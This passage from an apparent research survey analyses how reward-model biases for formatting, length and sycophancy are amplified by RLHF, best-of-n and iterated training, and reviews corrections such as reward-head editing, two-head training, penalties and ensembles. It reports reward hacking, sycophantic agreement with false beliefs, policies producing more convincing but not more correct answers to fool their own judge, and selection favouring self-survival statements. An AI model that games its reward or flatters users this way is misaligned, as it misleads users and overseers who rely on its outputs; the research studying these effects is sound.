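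Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and those of lists by only 3.4, although the reward model chose the two formats almost equally often in the test with stripped copies. That test doesn't measure the size of the bonus or any difference in quality between responses with and without a format, which is also part of the reward gap.

Ordinary preference data can have an effect similar to the rise in bold text from 0.4% to 26.9%. Two earlier models trained from the same starting point, using reward models with nothing planted, wrote bold text in 41.5% and 7.9% of their responses. Offline DPO experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct give better evidence that the planted pairs had an effect, because they compared several reward models on the same policy. The reward model without planted pairs made both formats more common. Planting bold text increased bold text further, and planting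 both formats increased both.

The win rates rose along with the formatting. However, when GPT-4 compared bold responses with copies that had the bold removed, it chose the bold version in 89.5% of pairs, counting ties as half, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to formatting.

### Editing the reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, removed offsets from finished reward models. The last step of such a model is a weighted sum,

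r = w · h + b,

where h is the list of numbers by which the network represents a response and w, the reward head, holds the weights. BiasReducer changes only w. For each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, an auxiliary network learns to estimate from h how strongly a response shows the feature. If C is the covariance between h and this estimate, the edited head is

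w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C.

At λ = 1, the edited score no longer covaries with the estimate. A smaller λ leaves part of the bonus in place, and a larger one turns it into a penalty. For each feature, Liu and colleagues chose the λ that changed scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. One version applies a single edit, and another combines up to four within the same accuracy limit.

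Under weak optimization, a feature grows in proportion to its covariance with the reward, so removing the covariance should stop the growth. But the edit removes the covariance measured across responses to many prompts, while growth depends on the covariance among responses to the same prompt. The edit also removes any reward that a feature earns because it tends to occur in better answers, so it is important to test how the edit affects quality.

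For best-of-n, the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model scored the same candidates. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the selected responses, with instructions to ignore length and formatting when rating quality from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the result with the original head, then with up to four edits:

| Policy and n | Words | Needlessly verbose | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
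| Qwen3-4B, 16 | 246, 221 | 65%, 55% | 4.84, 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, 64 | 253, 220 | 64%, 55% | 4.82, 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, 256 | 265, 228 | 65%, 59% | 4.96, 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16 | 263, 225 | 70%, 57% | 4.16, 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 263, 218 | 72%, 57% | 4.54, 4.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 256 | 267, 225 | 74%, 62% | 4.43, 4.49 |

The growth law predicts that the extra length from a graded offset rises in proportion to the average best score, which is 1.77, 2.34 and 2.83 standard deviations at these values of n. For Qwen, the edits removed an average of 25, 33 and 37 words. Given the first figure, the law predicts 33 and 40 for the other two, close to the observed values. For Llama, the edits removed 38, 45 and 42 words, which does not show the predicted growth. Liu and colleagues give no error estimates for these averages, so the mismatch could be chance.

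They also trained both policies with GRPO for 80 rounds and tested them on 100 new prompts. With the original head, Qwen's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, and the share judged needlessly verbose rose from 53% to 74%. With the edited head, the average after training was 285 words and the verbose share was 58%. Llama's responses grew from 301 to 318 words with the original head and shrank to 291 with the edited one. With the edited head, 4% of Qwen's responses and 3% of Llama's were sycophantic, compared with 8% and 11% with the original. On 100 prompts, these are differences of only four and eight responses.

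Judged quality for Qwen was 4.53 with the edited head and 4.29 with the original, and for Llama it was nearly equal with either head. The experiments show no loss in quality, though they are too small to rule out a slight one.

### Separating a feature from quality during training

*ODIN* (2024) addresses length during reward model training. The reward model has two output heads, one for quality and one for length, and trains on the usual preference pairs with a loss designed to separate the two signals. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head. A length penalty, by contrast, subtracts a preset amount per word, regardless of what the reward model has learned about length. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the penalty lowered judged quality.

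Zhang and colleagues adapted the two-head design to formatting. Their loss penalizes correlation between the quality head's output and the number of bold words or list items, and encourages that correlation in the other head. This works badly when a format is rare. Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of responses, so the correlation within a training batch was unstable, and accuracy in RewardBench's chat category fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. They restored accuracy to 98.0% by grouping the pairs that contained bold text and skipping the correlation term in batches without it.

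With this change, correcting for both formats brought the win rates of bold text and lists down from 89.0% and 92.5% to 50.5% and 53.0%. Accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points in any RewardBench category and rose by 4.6 points in reasoning. Two reward models can thus have similar accuracy even though one nearly always favors a format and the other is almost indifferent to it. (For this comparison, the researchers had removed the test pairs in which only one response was formatted.)

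Deleting every training pair with a formatted response also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Zhang and colleagues used a corrected reward model to re-rank existing chatbots and did not train new policies against it.

### Penalties on agreement

For sycophancy, the simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents amplification is the correction given earlier, β ln(m₁/m₀). Shapira and colleagues derive it in Theorem 6 by finding, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference policy does, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the policy that training would otherwise produce. Because every agreeing response loses the same amount of reward, the penalty changes the total probability of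 agreement but not the relative probabilities among agreeing responses or among the rest.

The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but does not reduce it below its starting level. If the reference policy endorses false beliefs 30% of the time, the corrected policy will too.

The exact penalty differs from prompt to prompt and is impractical to compute at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement at its starting level. Agreement on individual prompts can still change. Suppose the reference policy agrees 10% of the time on every prompt, and agreement adds 0.2 to the reward on half of the prompts and subtracts 0.2 on the other half. At β = 0.1, training without a penalty would produce agreement rates of 45% and 1.5%. A single penalty of 0.12 returns the average to 10%, but the policy still agrees about 20% of the time on the first half of the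 prompts and 0.4% on the second.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

Any such penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement, and optimization can exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the offset is 0.2, the detector misses one in ten agreeing responses, and the penalty exactly cancels the offset in the rest. At β = 0.1, agreement rises from 10% to 15%. At β = 0.05, it reaches 41%, and more than a third of all responses are agreeing ones that the detector misses.

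### Averaging several reward models

Unlike the corrections so far, an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, does not require someone to name the feature in advance. It can remove errors that the models make independently, but not an offset that they all share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, state this as a formula. If each of J models has an error made up of a shared part and an independent part, the variance of the averaged error is

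Var(shared part) + Var(independent part)/J.

If five reward models each have the running example's offset of 0.2 and their own random noise of standard deviation 0.5, averaging them reduces the noise to 0.22 and leaves the offset at 0.2. With best-of-16, the average quality of the selected response rises from 1.58 to 1.73 standard deviations, and the feature's share rises from 13.1% to 13.4%. Selection responds more strongly to everything the models share, including the offset, when there is less noise. Under policy optimization, averaging does not change the factor exp(δ/β).

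Disagreement between the members doesn't reveal a shared offset either. Afrin and Shihab prove that one can add any quantity to true quality and subtract it from every model's error without changing any score. So detecting the offset requires outside information about quality or further assumptions, as it does with biased raters. A stronger judge can supply that information, but random error in its ratings looks exactly like an error that all the members share. Using two judges with independent errors avoids this problem.

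Coste and colleagues mainly tested the removal of random error, since their gold model supplied the labels and no rater bias separated the labels from the gold score. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were correct and by about 75% when 25% of the labels were flipped.

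Averaging the five models' rewards still led to overoptimization when labels were flipped, but the two more cautious rules did not. All five models were trained on the same flipped labels, so they may have shared some of the resulting errors. Under PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization with a KL coefficient of only 0.01, compared with 0.2 for a single model, and lost almost no performance.

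In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, so their reward models could learn biases that raters share. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Within each set of 25, held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet for summaries and assistant replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

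Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. Models from the same pretraining run share some errors, so averaging their scores removes less error. Taking the minimum score worked less well than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum and median require the models to share a zero point, but ordinary training leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, so the researchers added a training term that pulled the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

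Some distortions persisted even in the most varied ensembles. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Such errors are to be expected when every ensemble member learns the same offset from the same data.

Later work has made ensembles more efficient without solving this problem. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one network three reward heads and used the lowest score. Under PPO, this matched an ensemble of three separate models on gold reward, with less memory and training time. But heads on a shared network are even less likely to differ in their offsets. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that ensembles can't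 eliminate reward hacking when their members make similar errors, and the two-proxy ensemble that Wang and colleagues tested lowered judged quality.

### Substitution between features

According to the formula for the optimal policy, suppressing one feature should not make another more common if the two are independent. The odds of each feature grow by its own factor exp(δ/β), so removing a bonus for lists would not affect the growth of compliments.

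When two features exclude each other, removing the reward offset for one can make the other more common. Suppose 10% of responses present their content as a list, 10% as a table, and the rest as plain text, and the reward model adds 0.2 for either format. At β = 0.1, lists and tables each rise to 32%. If a developer removes the bonus for lists, lists fall to 6%, but tables rise to 45%.

Under GRPO, removing one bonus can lead the policy to learn another, even when the two features are independent, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group. Among equally good responses, a bonus of 0.2 for lists outweighs a bonus of 0.01 for compliments. When the larger bonus is removed, the smaller one is the only remaining difference in score, and the division scales it up to a full-sized advantage.

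Reward models themselves can shift in this way. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a reward model fine-tuned to counter several known biases, but not formatting. Its preference for bold text was 77.5%, down from 95.5% in the model it started from, while its preference for lists was 84.0%, up from 68.5%. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods such as ODIN generally target one bias and must be redesigned for each additional one, so they could still allow such shifts.

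There is less evidence from trained policies. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a length penalty increased the share of proxy gains that gold reward did not match. Substitution would produce this pattern, but they did not identify a replacement feature. A factorial experiment that changes the rewards for several features separately, described later with the forecasts, would be a better test for substitution. In GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues, the edited reward model made both policies less verbose and less sycophantic than the original did, so neither feature replaced the other. The reported results do not cover formatting or confidence, where a replacement could still have appeared.

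## Repeated rounds of RLHF in theory and simulation

Developers often repeat the whole RLHF procedure, which is called iterated RLHF. In each new round, the current policy generates responses, raters compare them, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons and optimize the policy again. A round of optimization produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for such responses. New comparisons can correct those scores, but if raters are biased toward a feature, the comparisons also pass that bias to the reward model again.

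Three choices determine how one round affects the next:

- **Data.** The developers can train the new reward model on the latest comparisons only, or on all comparisons so far.
- **Starting point.** Each round can begin from the original policy or from the latest one.
- **Anchor.** The KL penalty can measure distance from the original policy or from the latest one.

In theory, the optimal policy depends on the anchor, not the starting point. Real runs usually stop short of the optimum, so the starting point matters too, especially when the KL coefficient is small.

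### How an offset accumulates

In the running example, one round at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(δ/β) ≈ 1.49. If the anchor moves to the latest policy, each round applies its factor to the odds that the previous round produced. After k rounds,

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + … + r_k)/β),

and the log-odds of the feature have risen by (δ₁ + … + δ_k)/β, where δ_k is the offset in round k. If the anchor stays at the original policy, only the latest reward model counts, and the rise is δ_k/β.

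| Round | Anchor moves, offset persists | Anchor fixed, offset persists | Anchor moves, offset halves each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 14.2% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 14.2% | 19.4% |
| limit | 100% | 14.2% | 19.8% |

These figures illustrate the case where every round reaches the exact optimum with the same β, and do not describe any real system.

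If the anchor moves to the latest policy after each round and the reward stays constant, five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same policy as one run at β = 0.1. The KL divergence from the latest anchor understates the total change, because each round moves the policy only about 2 nats from its anchor, but after five rounds the policy is about 50 nats from where it began.

In the last column, retraining removes the offset but not the growth it has already caused. With a fixed anchor and an offset that halves, the share would go from 14.2% to 11.9% and then back toward 10%. However, the fixed anchor also limits average quality, which stays 2 standard deviations above the original policy's, whereas five rounds with a moving anchor raise it by 10 standard deviations.

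An offset might also vary between rounds, for instance with the working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss. If each round's offset were +0.2 or −0.2 at random, the shifts would partly cancel. After five rounds, the total change in log-odds would have a standard deviation of 0.89, whereas a constant offset of +0.2 would raise the log-odds by 2.0.

### Retraining on chosen outputs

The same accumulation can occur without a reward model or a KL penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a generator that is repeatedly retrained on the outputs people choose. In each round, users pick one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r), up to rescaling, so t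 rounds are equivalent to one RLHF run with KL penalty weight β = 1/t. With a reward offset of 0.2, five rounds would raise a feature's frequency from 10% to 23% of outputs.

Fewer options weaken the effect. If users choose between two equally good outputs, one round raises the share to 10.9%, compared with 11.9% when the number of options, K, is very large.

Mixing in examples from the original distribution limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the ratio λ of chosen to original examples is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)). If users choose between two equally good outputs (K = 2) and their choices make up a third of the training data (λ = 1/2), the bound is 0.69 nats and the feature's share settles at about 10.5%. Without the original examples, the share would approach 100%.

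They also ran the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose. Because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, the class proportions grew increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

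The effect of a reward offset grows more slowly under repeated best-of-n selection. *BOND* (2024), a method for training a policy to imitate best-of-n, uses the fact that applying best-of-n M times equals best-of-n^M from the original policy. Four rounds of best-of-16 therefore equal best-of-65,536, which raises the feature's share in the running example to about 20.5%. The log-odds grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, because each round adds less to the winning score than the one before.

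### Errors that new labels correct

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF. Their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Coste and colleagues had used. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels and optimized the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

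Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | newest set only; all sets together; an equal sample from each set, with the total size held constant |
| Reward | newest proxy; mean of all proxies so far; lowest of their scores; one proxy with averaged weights |
| Starting policy | original policy; latest policy; a weighted average of the last round's policy before and after training |

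Overoptimization shrank from round to round. When each round kept all the data and restarted from the original policy, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, and gold reward at a given KL divergence rose. Most methods improved little after the third round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL divergence with every way of combining the data, as long as each round restarted from the original policy.

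Keeping all the data worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the proxy trained this way had four times as many comparisons as the first-round proxy, which probably explains part of its advantage. But proxies trained only on the newest set also did much better than the first-round proxy with no more data, which suggests that comparisons between the policy's newer responses also help.

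How the researchers combined the proxies mattered less. With the smaller proxies, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest proxy. With the larger ones, using the mean or the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data.

Proxy and gold scores still differed somewhat after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of these scores as well as their averages. The distributions grew more alike early in each run, then moved apart again at high KL divergence, even in later rounds. They moved apart fastest in the first round.

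Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it discarded the previous round's optimization and limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which left less to optimize. Starting from the weighted average gave steady improvement but did not recover the seeds that had overoptimized most. It benefited from larger proxies, and Wolf and colleagues expect that it might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

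The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, too small to keep the policy near its anchor, so the starting point probably mattered more than the anchor. A policy that continued from the latest version was in effect trained in one long run with a changing reward.

The gold model supplied all the labels in this simulation and also defined success, so the labels had no persistent bias. Retraining could correct a proxy's mistakes because the new labels contradicted them. The same would happen with the earlier proxy that keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Raters comparing overlong responses would tend to prefer the shorter one, and a retrained proxy would learn to penalize length.

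A bias that raters share isn't corrected this way, because they bring it to every new set of comparisons. The reward model may even learn it more precisely from the new data if lists have become more common, because more pairs then contain one response with a list and one without. These make up about half of all pairs when 45% of responses have lists, compared with 18% when 10% do.

Performative stability, a property Wolf and colleagues discuss, helps to separate these cases. A reward model is stable in this sense if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's responses produces the same reward model. They note that PPO is not guaranteed to converge to such a model, because a small change in the reward can change the policy a great deal. Even a reward model that has converged may be inaccurate. In the running example, the reward model with the 0.2 offset is already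 stable, as long as the raters keep their lean and the policy keeps producing mixed pairs.

### When good answers carry the bias

RLHF can amplify a feature even if raters don't like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers also carried an unwanted feature. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half the time the model gave a helpful and safe answer that kept mentioning "AI", and otherwise it gave a poor or harmful answer without the word.

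GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With twenty human raters and about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time.

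The reward model trained on these pairs still learned to give the word higher scores. On 1,000 new pairs of similar answers, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. The average difference was 0.61 points, or 0.36 standard deviations of the scores across all test responses. This is a true offset, which arose without any bias among the raters. PPO and DPO raised the share of responses with the word from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-n also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and statements in favor of the model's own survival.

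Hahm and colleagues then selected responses with four reward models that had not been trained on this data. In pairs of similar answers, all four scored the version without "AI" higher 70% to 87% of the time, yet best-of-n made the word more common. Skywork-Reward, for example, had a negative offset, scoring answers with the word 4.5 points lower when the content was similar. But among the policy's own responses, the reward gap was 31 points in favor of those with the word, because they were far better answers.

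This result with independent reward models shows a limit of selection more than a flaw in the reward. If nearly all the good answers a policy can write mention "AI", even a perfect reward model will select them. Two further experiments separate these two causes. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, best-of-n no longer made the word more common. When they differed slightly in quality, the share of answers with the word still rose from 11% to 33% at n = 16.

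The other experiment used the biased preference data to train reward models for ordinary policies, in which the word had no link to quality. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, PPO had raised the word's share from 10% to 21% for Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. This growth can be attributed to the reward model, and it was much smaller than in the policy built to link the word to quality.

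Hahm and colleagues also ran five rounds of iterated RLHF. They kept all the preference data and restarted from the initial policy each round, which was the most robust configuration in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. In the second and third rounds, the word spread about as fast as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but the win rate then improved more slowly too.

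The composition of the preference data helps to explain the delay:

| Round | Only the preferred response mentions "AI" | Both do | Neither does | Only the rejected response does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 18.6% | 0.04% |

Each later round added pairs for 2,560 new prompts to the original 5,120. Judging from the percentages, about six pairs favored the answer without the word "AI" in the first round, and still about six in the fifth. The new pairs diluted the misleading evidence, but almost none contradicted it. The best policy from each round mentioned "AI" in nearly every response, so raters hardly ever saw a good answer without the word. Pairs of similar answers with and without "AI" would probably have helped, since GPT-4.1 usually preferred the version without it.

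Hahm and colleagues built in the link between the word and quality deliberately, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Their experiments support the claim that iterated RLHF can preserve a bias when the policy's own samples hide the better alternative. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues support the claim that retraining corrects errors that new labels contradict. Neither study includes raters with a constant bias toward a feature, so neither tests the case in which the share reaches 45% after five rounds.

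### Rounds with an uncorrected reward

Experiments that never retrain the reward model come closer to that case, because any offset persists. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for three rounds of DPO against one fixed reward model. Each round started from the latest policy and also used it as the anchor. Responses averaged 1,376 characters before training, 2,058 after the first round and about 5,600 after the third. The final policy won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Preview, but only 45.5% after a correction for length. When the researchers added a length penalty from the second round on, the final average was 2,045 characters and the corrected win rate was 50.5%.

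Length grew by a similar factor each round, not by a similar amount. For a graded offset, the recursion predicts slower growth if the spread of length stays constant, but the spread may have widened as responses got longer. The three points don't test the formula precisely, because the researchers chose the KL coefficient separately for each round and the first round used existing responses instead of the policy's own.

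*AIPO* (2024) offers another hypothesis for why responses grow longer in iterative DPO. Responses from the same policy are similar, which makes them hard for a reward model to rank accurately. A fixed offset would then decide more of the comparisons. In the running example, the response with the feature wins 56% of mixed pairs when the standard deviation of quality is 1, and 76% when it is 0.2.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tracked a wider set of features over four rounds. GPT-4o named the most prominent features of each response, such as conciseness, vividness or format. The distribution of these features drifted further from that of the initial DPO policy with each round, whether the pairs were labeled by an external reward model or by the policy's own implicit reward. Average response length rose from 1,409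 to 1,709 characters with the external reward model and to 2,412 with the implicit reward. The two methods used different KL coefficients, so the comparison doesn't show that self-labeling caused the extra growth. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes a related feedback loop, in which outputs are reused in later training.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes deliberately updating the anchor during a single DPO run, either by copying the current policy into it at set intervals or by gradually blending in the policy's weights. By the recursion above, a persistent offset could then accumulate within that run.

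A similar pattern appears when the judge's error concerns correctness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on grade-school mathematics, using each policy's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. An output format that suppressed reasoning kept accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In a five-round test, acceptance held at around 90% and accuracy barely changed. The original judge, held fixed, accepted 89% of the wrong answers after one round, up from 65%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

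Repeating the loop gave the judge no new information about which answers were right. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, using the same algorithm and data, the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed almost constant and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer also worked and did not need a reference solution. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution.

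## Offsets observed in existing reward models and deployed chatbots

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the offset, the gold reward or both. Offsets that arise in ordinary preference training are harder to measure, because nobody has a score for true quality. Researchers estimate them by correlating reward with a feature across naturally written responses, or by editing that feature in a response and scoring both versions. Editing gives a closer estimate, provided that it leaves the rest of the response alone, because the correlation also includes any real link between the feature and quality.

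### Length and reward in natural responses

Early open reward models gave scores that correlated strongly with response length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic dialogue preferences (RLCD), then optimized a policy against each reward model with PPO.

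| Dataset | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 70% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from grouping responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers.

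Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close a response came to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO, and the two methods were equally close on the other datasets. Any preference for length among the raters can't fully explain this result, because the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy towards more descriptive answers and away from repetition.

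A correlation of 0.72 between length and reward means that a response one standard deviation longer than the mean scores, on average, 0.72 standard deviations higher, compared with about 0.2 in the running example with a graded offset. If that correlation held among responses to a single prompt and scores were normal, best-of-16 would return answers averaging 1.3 standard deviations longer than the mean. This estimate is rough because Singhal and colleagues computed the correlations within batches, which may mix prompts.

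Accuracy was again an unreliable indicator of the size of the correlation between length and reward. On RLCD, one change to reward model training lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 while accuracy stayed at 80%. On WebGPT, balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that the model trained on unbalanced pairs had learned little besides length.

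Newer reward models show much weaker correlations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older DeBERTa-based model and four recent ones, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They scored 64 candidate responses to each of 512 prompts and correlated reward with length within each prompt. The absolute correlation averaged 0.10 across the five models, half the graded offset in the running example. If scores were normally distributed, a correlation of that size would make the highest-scoring of 256 responses 0.28 standard deviations longer than average. On grade-school math problems, the absolute correlation averaged 0.076.

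The correlation between length and score was larger when responses to different prompts were pooled. Across the RewardBench 2 responses, it was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the ranking. Some prompts draw responses that are both longer and higher-scoring, which can raise the pooled correlation but not the correlation within a prompt. The pooled and within-prompt measurements used different responses, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

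None of these correlations separates a length bonus from the value of a fuller answer. The experiments by Wang and colleagues can, because they include a gold reward. Among responses to the same prompt during training, doubling the length went with a rise of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations in proxy reward. The gold reward changed by between −0.05 and +0.04, and the proxy reward's rise exceeded that change by 0.07 to 0.15. These figures are in pooled standard deviations. The spread within a prompt is typically smaller, so they would probably be somewhat larger in within-prompt standard deviations.

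However, proxy and gold reward rose with length at almost the same rate on the starting policies' responses. The length offset emerged only as training changed the responses, so a measurement before training would have missed it.

### Edits that change one feature

Some recent reward models penalize long answers when correctness is held fixed. Fein and colleagues took a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words on average) to each of a set of grade-school math problems. They had a language model expand the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model with no length offset should prefer the original and expanded correct solutions to the wrong one equally often.

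The DeBERTa model picked the correct solution at chance rates when the solutions had their original lengths, but usually picked it when it was longer. Several newer models, including Skywork-Llama-8B despite its positive pooled correlation, instead favored shorter answers and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers had curated these models' training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this correction can overshoot.

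A smaller edit showed that the reward models penalized hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored the same wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy by changing the user's message but not the candidate answers. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, which means the suggestion's effect exceeded the model's original margin for the right answer in those cases. Shapira and colleagues likewise found higher rewards for agreeing with false beliefs on a substantial share of prompts.

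Longer edits risk changing more than the intended feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting each response twice. In one example, a short, carelessly typed answer about video games scored 0.117 and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, which suggests a length bonus of 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.147. Both rewrites have GPT-4o's tidier prose, so comparing them gives a length effect of 0.007.

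The double-rewrite method was tested on a feature that should have no effect on reward, whether a film review begins with a vowel. Typos were added only to reviews that did, and the effect of the first letter on a reward model's scores was then estimated in three ways. Comparing the reviews directly showed a penalty for vowels that grew with the number of typos, as did comparing originals with single rewrites. The double rewrite correctly gave an effect near zero.

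The double rewrite gave much smaller length effects for leading reward models than a plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing natural responses. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. This is plausible for typos but less certain for length, because asking for a longer answer may also add new content.

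*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the same double rewriting on 100 queries for each feature. The reward models it tested scored the version with a list or similar structure higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. People also tended to prefer structure, and the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. They differed on more than half of the pairs testing vague and jargon-heavy answers, so errors may be larger for features that the models favor less strongly.

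These win rates, like those for planted formats, don't give the size of a bonus. If an edit's effect on reward is normally distributed across pairs, a win rate of 89.5% means that the average effect is 1.25 times the effect's standard deviation, and 60.1% means that it is 0.26 times. But the size of that standard deviation relative to the standard deviation of rewards within a prompt is unknown.

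*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs from its reward models' training data. When only one response had a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In reward units, this is a log-odds of 0.64, about three times the lean in the running example, and it includes any real advantage of the structured answers. The reward models chose structured answers more often, 89.5% of the time, but this doesn't show that they exaggerated the annotators' preference, because even a small constant bonus wins every comparison between otherwise identical answers.

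### Values inherited from the base model

Offsets can come from the language model a reward model is trained from, as well as from preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that some of the language model's leanings persist in the reward model. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "love".

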